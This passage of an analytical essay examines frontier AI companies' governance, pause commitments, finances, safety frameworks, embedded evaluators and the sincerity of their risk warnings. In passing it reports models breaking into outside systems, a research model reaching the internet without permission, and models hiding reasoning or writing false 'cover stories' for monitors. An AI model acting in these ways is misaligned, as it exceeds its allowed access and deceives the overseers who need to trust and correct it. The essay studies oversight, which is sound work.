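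OpenAI's chief executive and staff together defeated its board in 2023, and their counterparts at Anthropic apparently have a legal way to do the same. Anthropic could reply that its employees are also a check on the founders, because the founders would need their votes and many employees joined because they worry about AI. That is plausible, but the employees also own shares, so the vote would affect their own wealth.

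Outsiders will find it hard to enforce the Trust's rules. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, points out that shareholders who sue to enforce the trust agreement must hold at least 10 percent of the relevant voting power for a year, and keep it throughout the lawsuit. If about a third of Anthropic's stock carries no vote, that requires roughly $100 billion of shares at the offering price. The trustees, the company and the founders' group can enforce the agreement without meeting this threshold. Delaware law sets a much lower threshold for shareholders who think a listed public benefit corporation has failed to balance its duties, allowing them to sue with $2 million of stock. Members of the public who own no shares cannot use either route.

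Ann Lipton, a law professor whom Tangermann also quotes, says that the Trust and the founders hold the real power, so people can only decide whether to trust them. I think this is nearly right. The Trust makes it harder for investors to push Anthropic into something reckless, but it helps much less if the founders are wrong about the risk.

### Google DeepMind inside Alphabet

Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, an ordinary corporation with no trust or charity overseeing it. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, control the company through shares with extra votes. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it agreed to set up an ethics board, whose members it never named. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that DeepMind had spent years asking for a more independent legal structure and that Google had refused.

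Google has relied on stated principles instead. "Don't be evil" appeared in its 2004 prospectus, where, as ABC News notes, it had no legal force. In 2018 Google promised not to build AI for weapons, but it removed that promise from its principles in February 2025. However, Alphabet earned about $100 billion in 2024, mostly from advertising, so unlike a company that sells only AI, it could delay a model for six months without worrying about survival. Its structure still gives nobody outside management a way to require such a delay.

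### Who decides when to stop?

OpenAI's 2018 promise to assist a safety-conscious rival that is ahead applies only if the rival also shares OpenAI's values. OpenAI suggested that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". OpenAI would judge the rival's values, caution and chances, and the two companies would then have to negotiate the terms. OpenAI has not stepped aside for anyone, which is consistent with the promise because a company can nearly always believe that it is as far along as its rivals or somewhat more careful.

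Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy was more exact. It sorted models into safety levels, based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs, and listed the protections each level needed. If Anthropic's models were about to become too dangerous for its existing protections, it would pause training until stronger ones were ready. Anthropic defined the levels, ran the tests and interpreted the results, but outsiders could at least compare what it did with a written standard.

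Even this version had an exception for extreme emergencies, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that it threatened imminent catastrophe. Critics later accused Anthropic of quietly dropping commitments, including one to define the next safety level before training models at the current one. In February 2026, Anthropic gave up its promise to pause regardless of what its competitors were doing.

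Under Anthropic's present policy, its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the company has assessed a risk adequately and may proceed. Sharma describes one important exception. If the case for proceeding relies heavily on the claim that Anthropic adds little to the risks other developers already create, both the board and the Trust must approve it. This is the replaceability argument again, and requiring two more bodies to approve it is a real check. But Sharma asks who would ensure that they had done so before the release, and how they and management would resolve a disagreement. Management could also avoid the check by relying on a different argument.

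OpenAI added its own clause about rivals to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its requirements. It would first confirm that the risk had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and determine that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to remain more protective than the other developer. OpenAI's leaders make the decision on the advice of an internal safety group, and a board committee oversees them. The 2018 Charter called for helping a careful competitor that was succeeding, whereas the 2025 clause lets OpenAI relax its own requirements when a competitor is careless. The duty to disclose any adjustment is still useful because it gives critics something to check.

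The statements of November 2026 are much broader. Amodei promised that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely, but he gave no test for this and named nobody outside the company to apply one. The condition also puts the burden of proof on pessimists, because thinking that no one yet knows how to make superintelligence safe, as many people at Anthropic do, does not show that it is impossible. Anthropic's biology trials, which neither confirmed the danger nor ruled it out, suggest that the evidence may stay ambiguous for a long time. Amodei's promise would not have applied in those cases, whereas a promise to stop unless there is good evidence of safety would have.

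Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman come closer to the stricter version. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *AI leaders beg* that they want developers to prove their safeguards before crossing each new capability threshold. Altman and Brockman also warned that humans might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond their understanding. But the limits they propose would apply to all developers. Until such limits exist, OpenAI alone decides whether humanity is about to lose control and whether that is a reason not to build.

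People inside the companies already disagree about this. According to VandeHei and Allen, many staff at both companies think it is no longer safe to release their strongest in-house models, and some would stop training new models altogether. It therefore matters a good deal whom Amodei means by "we" when he writes "we would stop".

### What a pause would cost

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* (Krudy, 2026) reports that the company had sold 980 million shares at $83 each, above the expected range of $70 to $78, raising $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. After a private sale to seven technology companies and the sale of some extra shares, Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion. OpenAI was still privately held in mid-November.

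In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $17.0 billion, more than twelve times as much as a year earlier. But its securities filing of 2 November, which Fortune reported on that month, showed that quarter-over-quarter growth had fallen to about 47 percent, from about 144 percent the quarter before, and that it had made an operating loss of $567 million. Mowshowitz thinks the slowdown came partly from a period when Anthropic's models were worse than its rivals'. If so, falling behind for a few months can be very expensive in this market.

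Anthropic has also promised to spend roughly $900 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. That is about thirteen years of revenue at the third quarter's annual rate of $68 billion. Zinner puts the amount due in the twelve months after September at $70.7 billion, slightly more than a year's revenue at that rate. Because these promises are owed to outside parties that can enforce them, they bind Anthropic far more tightly than any commitment it has made to pause.

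Some of Anthropic's suppliers are also shareholders. Broadcom supplies it with computing equipment, has offered to lend it money to help pay for that equipment, and bought about $1 billion of its stock in November. Google is a supplier, an investor and a competitor. Their shares carry no vote, but their contracts set out when Anthropic can draw on financing and what happens if it does not pay. Zinner found no evidence that any supplier had used these terms to put pressure on the company. In a message to staff that leaked in 2025, about raising money from Gulf states, Amodei worried that the hope of future investment could give investors "soft power" over Anthropic. He wrote that the company should hold firm if they asked for anything.

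Sharma suggests that before approving a launch, every AI company should calculate how a 90-day delay would affect its finances. On Zinner's figures, Anthropic's bills for 90 days come to about $17 billion, around 15 percent of what it kept from the share sales. By Mowshowitz's count, it already had about $131 billion before those sales, and it would keep selling its existing models during the delay. Going public has therefore made a short pause easier to afford, regardless of how it has affected Anthropic's willingness to pause.

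Stopping for good would be harder, because commitments of $900 billion make sense only if revenue keeps growing quickly, which probably requires better models every few months. If Anthropic concluded that nobody could build AI safely, it would have to break or renegotiate some of the largest contracts any company has signed. It could rent its computing power to other developers, but they might use it to build the systems Anthropic had just decided were too dangerous.

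The people who would make the decision also have a lot of money at stake. Each founder owns about 240 million shares, worth about $20 billion at the offering price. All seven have pledged to give away 80 percent, which would leave each with about $4 billion. The pledge weakens the personal motive to keep going, though founders may still want to have more to give away.

### The pauses of 2026

Both companies held back in 2026. In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, training in which models learn from rewards. From 20 September to 1 October it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that frontier training now runs without live internet access, and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds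 of an order to halt.

Anthropic delayed pre-training its next model by six weeks. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. The company also pushed back its release schedule for frontier models. Amodei confirmed this on 30 November, eleven days after the shares began trading.

A commercial sacrifice is better evidence of restraint than any promise. Anthropic accepted a six-week delay to its next model, although about $8 billion of its commitments fall due in an average six weeks. It could use the idle chips to serve customers in the meantime. A month earlier, Mowshowitz had concluded from the company's filing that it would not slow down on its own. He also noted that it had told investors its business would lose to its rivals unless it could "close the loop", meaning that its AI would largely build better AI. The delay is a small but real exception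 to the rule that Anthropic slows down only when everyone does.

OpenAI's pauses are harder to interpret. The one in September followed a containment failure in which a model reached the internet without permission, so the company had good commercial reasons to fix the problem before continuing. Pausing was responsible, but a pause prompted by a safety concern before any incident would be stronger evidence that OpenAI will act against its commercial interest.

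There is also no public sign that OpenAI's Foundation or Anthropic's Trust forced any of these decisions. The managers seem to have made them themselves, which is encouraging about the managers but is little evidence that the structures meant to restrain them work. Those structures would matter most if the managers wanted to continue and somebody else thought they should stop, as last happened publicly in November 2023, when the managers prevailed.

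## What have voluntary commitments produced?

If only one company promises to be careful, keeping that promise puts it at a disadvantage to rivals that carry on as before. A joint promise should be easier to keep because the rivals make the same promise, and it should be harder to break quietly because they have a reason to complain. Frontier AI companies have made four important joint voluntary commitments since July 2023, each in the presence of at least one government.

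### The four joint promises

The first voluntary commitments came in July 2023, when OpenAI and several other companies made promises to the White House. No law required them to keep these promises, and the arrangement makes sense only if the companies can manage their own risks competently.

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, each agreeing to publish a safety framework. Each company writes its own framework, sets the thresholds at which it would act, and judges whether a model has crossed them, so it can avoid ever having to stop by setting the thresholds high enough.

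The promise to publish a safety framework was at least easy to check, and some companies broke it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists six signatories without a framework: 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. It does not list Samsung or IBM, which are also missing from METR's list of companies with frameworks, so there is apparently room for disagreement even about who has kept this promise. None of these eight companies seems to have faced a penalty.

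President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, after a series of incidents in which AI models had broken into outside systems. Microsoft and Amazon, which had published frameworks after Seoul, did not sign. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and makes sure they do not hack into other systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that any problems it finds get fixed. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls, and an independent committee of the company's board receives reports from everyone involved.

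The accord's four layers are much like the way banks organise their risk management. But government supervisors can inspect every layer at a bank and punish it for failures, whereas the accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies understood "that they have to self-police" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). He also said a committee of about ten people would oversee the whole enterprise. The signatories accepted that it might make sense to turn the four layers into law over time.

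People who signed or welcomed the accord disagreed about how much it had settled. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety. On the same day, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Because an internal team can find a problem and still fail to persuade managers, much depends on whether the board committee is willing to overrule those managers.

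The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November 2026. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not. The Next Web (November 2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, reported that the signatories promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. A company could arguably skip outside testing it considered inappropriate without breaking its promise.

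### What the safety frameworks commit companies to

Stelling and her colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates companies' risk management, assessed the twelve frameworks that companies had published by late 2025. They used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion was whether the company had stated the largest risk it would accept, perhaps as a number of deaths or an amount of economic damage. They scored each criterion from 0 percent, for a practice the framework left out, to 100 percent, for one it described in exemplary detail. Firm commitments ("we will") scored higher than tentative ones ("we may consider").

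The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups. They cover how a company finds risks, how it measures them against limits, what it does to reduce them, and who inside the company is responsible.

| Company | Overall | Governance | Reducing risks | Measuring risks | Finding risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% |
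| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% |
| Nvidia | 16% | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% |

These scores are low partly because the standard is demanding. Airlines and nuclear plants have had decades to develop their practices, and the researchers call their benchmark aspirational. It may be fairer to compare each company with what other AI companies already promise. A company that adopted the best provision from any of the twelve for each criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median of 18 percent.

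Almost no framework had a process for discovering previously unknown kinds of risk. All twelve scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk is acceptable, often because they used words such as "severe" without specifying how to measure severity. Several companies also measured risk relative to what their competitors were doing, which could lower standards across the industry.

The frameworks were also weak on governance, and seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. The six companies that later signed the White House accord averaged 25 percent for governance, ranging from 12 percent for Google DeepMind to 49 percent for Anthropic. The accord therefore addresses a real gap, and Google in particular would have to change its written policy considerably to reflect it.

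Most frameworks also leave the company free to decide whether to take serious steps such as pausing development. They use phrases like "may consider" and do not make clear who has the final say. Only Anthropic described in any detail an executive whose job is to manage these risks. Stelling and her colleagues conclude that the frameworks may be more useful for a company's own planning than for holding it to account.

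### What a score can miss

Rankings depend heavily on what the scorers count. Stelling and colleagues scored only the companies' frameworks and put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind, because Meta described its threat scenarios more explicitly and Google used more discretionary phrases. Two scorecards that looked at safety practices more broadly rated Google DeepMind higher. AI Lab Watch gave it 20 percent and Meta 5 percent, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, which uses 33 indicators in six areas, also placed it above Meta.

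A company's behaviour can also fall short of its framework. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without the usual report on the model. The draft framework set specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities, which xAI removed from the final version in August 2025. Grok 4 was already out by then, and its hacking ability exceeded the draft's thresholds.

A score can also be too low, because a company may take precautions that it never writes down. The researchers did not judge the quality of the practices in a framework, so a company could earn full marks for promising an external audit and then hire an incompetent auditor. Scores go out of date quickly. Anthropic's 34 percent is for a version of its policy that it replaced in February 2026, when it gave up its unconditional promise to pause.

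SaferAI disclosed its own conflict of interest, having helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. The researchers published their reasoning for all 780 scores, so readers can look for signs of favouritism.

California law may now give companies a reason to write vaguer frameworks. The state can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework. A company that writes "we may pause" will be harder to fine than one that writes "we will pause", though its framework will earn fewer points.

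### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator can compare a company's documents with what the company does. Part of the case for embedding is that, until recently, outsiders usually tested a model shortly before its public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, because the problem arose much earlier in development. An evaluator who sees only the finished model also learns little about the company's own monitoring, such as whether it covers every internal use of the model.

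Before the accord, in February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models for a pilot assessment, which METR published as the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The accord's external layer thus extended something four of its six signatories had already tried.

Anthropic's present terms go much further. Six METR employees now have workspace and equipment at the company, and internal tools similar to those its own risk assessment teams use, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto publication of METR's findings. It can require redactions in predefined categories of sensitive information, but it decides what belongs in them. METR may tell readers that Anthropic has redacted something and whether METR's conclusions depend on it.

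Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that the company wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything relevant to safety, for reasons of security and commercial secrecy. Independent evaluators see the evidence on the public's behalf and report their conclusions.

The first reports under these and earlier terms show how hard it is to combine deep access with openness. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older rules that let Anthropic veto the whole review. They saw only the company's internal Risk Report, and Anthropic redacted nothing. Two weeks later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on much deeper access. Anthropic could not veto this report's publication, but it redacted most of the evidence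 that METR found most informative.

Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Withholding this information could improve safety, if a faster race is more dangerous, but it could also help Anthropic keep its commercial lead, and readers cannot tell which reason mattered more. METR was free to share its overall conclusions about risk, but readers cannot check most of the best evidence for them.

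In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's models of 15 July had posed a low risk of catastrophe. Contrary to Anthropic, however, it thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that METR's assessment raised concern about how close the leading companies are to having AI build more powerful AI by itself, and that some people in the field called for regulation.

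### OpenAI's narrower terms

Altman pledged in September 2026 that outside evaluators would get "employee-like access" at OpenAI too. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the company's first assessors, each with a specific task.

Six people from Apollo will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

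Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, to review OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception. Under the terms described in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides whether to grant any further access they request. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. It controls its own report, but OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

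That last restriction covers unreleased models, where embedding matters most because outsiders can already test the released ones. The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can halt a release, will receive the complete findings, but the public will not.

Apollo cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. OpenAI may also ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

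Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees, who "tell you what you're missing," and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Transluce says its own access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but concludes that it does not meet Altman's pledge.

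### Are they like bank examiners?

Anthropic compares its arrangement to that of resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they supervise. Karpf objects that examiners are in banks only because the government requires it and backs them with the threat of heavy fines. Without that threat, he argues, industry captures its monitors, especially when a lot of money is involved.

Pay is central to his argument. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000. He says evaluators who earn similar salaries from Anthropic investors are not independent, while evaluators who earn a fifth as much for similar work at the next desk will eventually apply for a job at Anthropic. He compares the situation to that of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that earned large fees from Enron while approving its books, before Enron collapsed in 2001.

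METR has not accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations from employees of frontier developers, and Transluce is doing its pilot unpaid. Unlike Andersen, neither depends on fees from the company it assesses. Both still depend on the companies for access, and METR also uses significant amounts of free model tokens from them.

But refusing the companies' money does not close the pay gap, and may widen it. OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and "cool off periods", which are a common way to limit movement between evaluators and the companies they evaluate, but an evaluator can still join a company once the period ends.

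Social ties are harder to regulate. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with comparable ties might have to withdraw from an audit. A government regulator would have some of the same difficulty because it would recruit from the same small field.

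The terms do much less to address concerns about authority. Gyges argues that METR has no power over Anthropic that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR can publish a warning, but it cannot order changes as a bank supervisor can. METR wrote in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight.

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology thinks outside testers can find problems but cannot change companies' behaviour on their own (Rubio-Licht 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*). In her view, changing behaviour also requires measurement standards, a duty to fix deficiencies, and a clear division of responsibilities.

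Even with legal authority, auditors of AI companies would lack established standards. Financial auditors check accounts against set rules, whereas AI companies rarely make safety claims that anyone can cleanly verify. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, warns that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" assumes more than the science can yet support. Cotra notes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. A company may also have unintentionally trained its model to do well on the existing tests.

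An evaluator with legal powers would still have to rely heavily on judgment, but it could insist on seeing the evidence, and companies could not dismiss it for reaching an unwelcome conclusion. Anthropic has accepted that governments may have a role. EconoTimes reports that the company has set itself a deadline of 15 December 2026 to propose how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

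## Are the warnings sincere, or do they serve the companies?

Outside evaluators can check much of what a company writes about its models, but not why the company writes it. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were warning that their own technology might endanger humanity, while both companies were looking for investors ahead of stock market listings. Asked what the companies had to gain, experts including former government evaluators told the Associated Press that they seemed to want public favour and a chance to set the terms of their own safety rules. ABC News ran the story as *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026). President Trump has dismissed talk of risks to humanity as a "HOAX" designed to help China.

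People who distrust the warnings make four different charges, and often run them together:

- The warnings are advertising. If an AI system is clever enough to wipe out humanity, it is clever enough to do a company's accounts.
- The warnings are a distraction. Time that legislators spend on extinction is time they do not spend on surveillance or copyright.
- The warnings are a bid for rules that only large firms can afford to follow.
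- The people giving the warnings believe them, but reason in their own favour when they decide what to do about them.

Critics who call the warnings advertising or a distraction are usually accusing the companies of bad faith. Showing that company leaders mean what they say helps answer that accusation. It is a much weaker answer to the charges that they seek laws that suit them or find convenient arguments too convincing, because an honest person can do both.

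In March 2023, the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who studies the harms of AI, and two colleagues responded to an open letter in which a group of AI researchers and executives asked developers to pause for six months. They thought the letter's talk of "powerful digital minds" exaggerated what the systems could do and drew attention away from harms that were already happening, such as the exploitation of workers, the theft of data and the concentration of power in a few companies. That autumn, Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, argued that doomsday scenarios distracted from nearer dangers such as misinformation.

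David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs Trump's council of science and technology advisers, thinks the companies want rules that will hobble smaller rivals. Karpf, a scholar of political communication, accuses Dario Amodei only of reasoning in his own favour. Karpf believes Amodei has a conscience and means what he writes, though he does not extend this belief to Sam Altman or Elon Musk. He complains that Amodei's plan for slowing AI amounts to "a series of proposals that all benefit Anthropic".

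### Did the fears come before the companies?

The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, called the claims that the warnings are advertising, a distraction or a means of regulatory capture "clearly false". He argued that experts with no stake in the companies are just as worried, that the companies' leaders were worried before they had companies, and that such plots would be incredibly stupid.

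His evidence about timing is strongest for Amodei. On 27 October 2013, more than two years before OpenAI began work, Amodei took part in a discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, about how to reduce the risk from superintelligence. The transcript is 62 pages long. Amodei did not work in technology at the time, so he had no product to advertise.

By 2017 he worked at OpenAI, and he told the podcast 80,000 Hours that he hoped the organisations building AI could be made to cooperate as their number grew. That year he hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, as OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser. Hedley proposed to executives that AI companies might avoid a catastrophic arms race by forming a coalition and eventually working with an international body modelled on NATO. Hedley remembered OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman returning repeatedly to the question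 "How do we win?" Alexander takes this account from The New Yorker.

This makes it very hard to believe that Amodei invented his fears to sell Claude. It also shows that someone else there was thinking mainly about beating competitors. Altman's early record is more ambiguous. In his 2015 emails to Musk, he discussed the dangers of AI, but he also wanted to delay a public letter on regulation until OpenAI was running. His fear may well have been real, but he was already thinking about when expressing it would be most useful.

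### How worried are other researchers?

Alexander bases his claim about independent experts mainly on a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences. Most were academics with no company affiliation. Over half gave at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and 72 percent wanted AI safety research given higher priority.

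An earlier and larger survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), gave somewhat lower figures. It covered 2,778 researchers in 2023. The published version, by Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart, reports that between 38 and 51 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on the wording of the question. On one wording, which 1,321 people answered, the median was 5 percent, but a minority gave very large numbers, which raised the mean to 16.2 percent. From the same answers, a newspaper could accurately report either that the typical researcher sees a one in twenty chance of disaster or that researchers on average see a one in six chance.

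People who worry about AI may also be more willing to answer a survey about it, and some critics thought the results were overblown, as the title of Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* indicates. In an extreme case, people who had chosen to attend a public event on AI risk at Harvard gave an average answer of 50.5 percent to a similar question, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The surveys of conference authors are much less selective, but they probably still overstate the worry somewhat.

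Even so, they are strong evidence against a corporate plot. If a third of the most worried respondents had stayed silent, many hundreds of researchers who own no share in Anthropic or OpenAI would still have described a serious risk of extinction. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) adds evidence from a newer survey, in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

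The surveys do not show that outsiders are as worried as people inside the companies. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers from frontier companies and universities in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but the academics were more sceptical that it would lead to explosive growth. This may be because company researchers know more, since they see unreleased models, or because they have absorbed the beliefs of the people around them, and interviews can't determine which.

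Alexander's examples of famous independent experts are a little less independent than he suggests. He says that neither Geoffrey Hinton nor Yoshua Bengio, who helped invent modern AI, was affiliated with a major AI company, but Hinton worked at Google until he resigned in 2023 to speak about the dangers. His resignation does make it hard to explain his warnings as publicity for Google. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, runs an AI company worth $3 billion and says he is not worried, so running an AI company does not lead everyone to warn about extinction.

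In *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in* (2026), Karpf agrees that the warnings are not just marketing, but argues that other people have no reason to believe something merely because AI researchers do. He thinks practically everyone in AI safety also belongs to the Rationalists, a movement with its own shared assumptions, so their agreement may be weaker evidence than the same agreement among independent people. This objection is fair when applied to the staff of a few companies and nonprofits, but less convincing when applied to more than a thousand researchers who have published conference papers, most of whom have no particular connection to the movement.

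### What staff and leavers show

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic after three years working on the early training of models there and at OpenAI. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), which collected his posts and the replies, quotes him as adding, "This is not a marketing stunt." He said that executives and senior researchers often soften their language in the press to sound sensible. If a company were using fear as advertising, one would expect it to sound more frightened in public than in private.

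Several people at the companies agreed with him under their own names. Anna Wang of Anthropic, formerly of Google DeepMind, wrote that such fears were common among her peers and that nobody yet had a workable scientific plan for AI that improves itself. Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, said many researchers there believed they were building something that could kill everyone. Drake Thomas of Anthropic wrote that he would give up all his equity for a 1 percent better chance of survival. Zeteo asked whether he and his colleagues would still say so once Anthropic's listing had made them rich.

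People who have already given up money are more persuasive. Alexander writes that Coxon probably lost equity worth millions of dollars. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, though this could have cost him $2 million. Alexander is not neutral, since he and Kokotajlo wrote a well-known AI forecast together, but the refusal is not in dispute, and it is hard to see how it promoted any product. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, who left OpenAI in 2021 and was later one of Anthropic's first trustees, warned of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term".

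People who resign in public are unlikely to be typical of those who stay. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement signed by 1,171 employees of frontier companies, offers broader evidence. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan. They wrote that competition pressed every company not to slow down by itself. Signing required little sacrifice, and the statement asked the government to act first. One signatory, John Schulman, also wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate without waiting for the government.

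By November some employees at Anthropic and OpenAI wanted to go further. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They described calls to keep the strongest models unreleased or to stop training new ones. They also described models that hid their reasoning or wrote a false "cover story" to satisfy the people monitoring them. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even when this cost it money. OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

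The story also offers some support for the view that the warnings are advertising. It appeared five days after Anthropic's shares began trading, and having a secret model too powerful to release can make a technology company look attractive. Mills's sources were anonymous, so readers cannot tell how many were junior or what they had to gain. But the story is unlikely to have been planted as publicity, because the sources also told her they feared executives would choose profits over safety, and several employees thought their leaders were out of touch with the danger.

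### Advertising

The early fears, the worried outsiders and the costly resignations are strong evidence against the charge that the companies made up the danger to promote themselves. Alexander also has a point that such a plot would be stupid, because a company that tells the world its product may kill everyone invites governments to restrict it and gives its own staff a reason to leave.

That last argument is weaker than it looks, because the strategy has not obviously failed. Anthropic sold its shares above the expected price range two months after Amodei's gravest warnings. The buyers may have ignored the warnings, or they may have taken them as a sign of how capable Claude would become, in which case the warnings worked as advertising whether or not anyone intended them to.

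The subject of a warning also matters. A bank learns a good deal from hearing that a new model can break into well-defended networks, but an office manager learns nothing useful from hearing that AI might end the human race. The best way to check a warning about a model's abilities is to test whether the model can do what the company describes. Britain's AI Security Institute confirmed that OpenAI's newest models could break into its hardest test network. An unreleased version of Claude has also proved the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had been trying to do for more than 150 years. The companies have not had to exaggerate what their systems can do to impress people, so Bender and Gebru's complaint about inflated abilities, which was reasonable in early 2023, is much less convincing now.

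### Distraction

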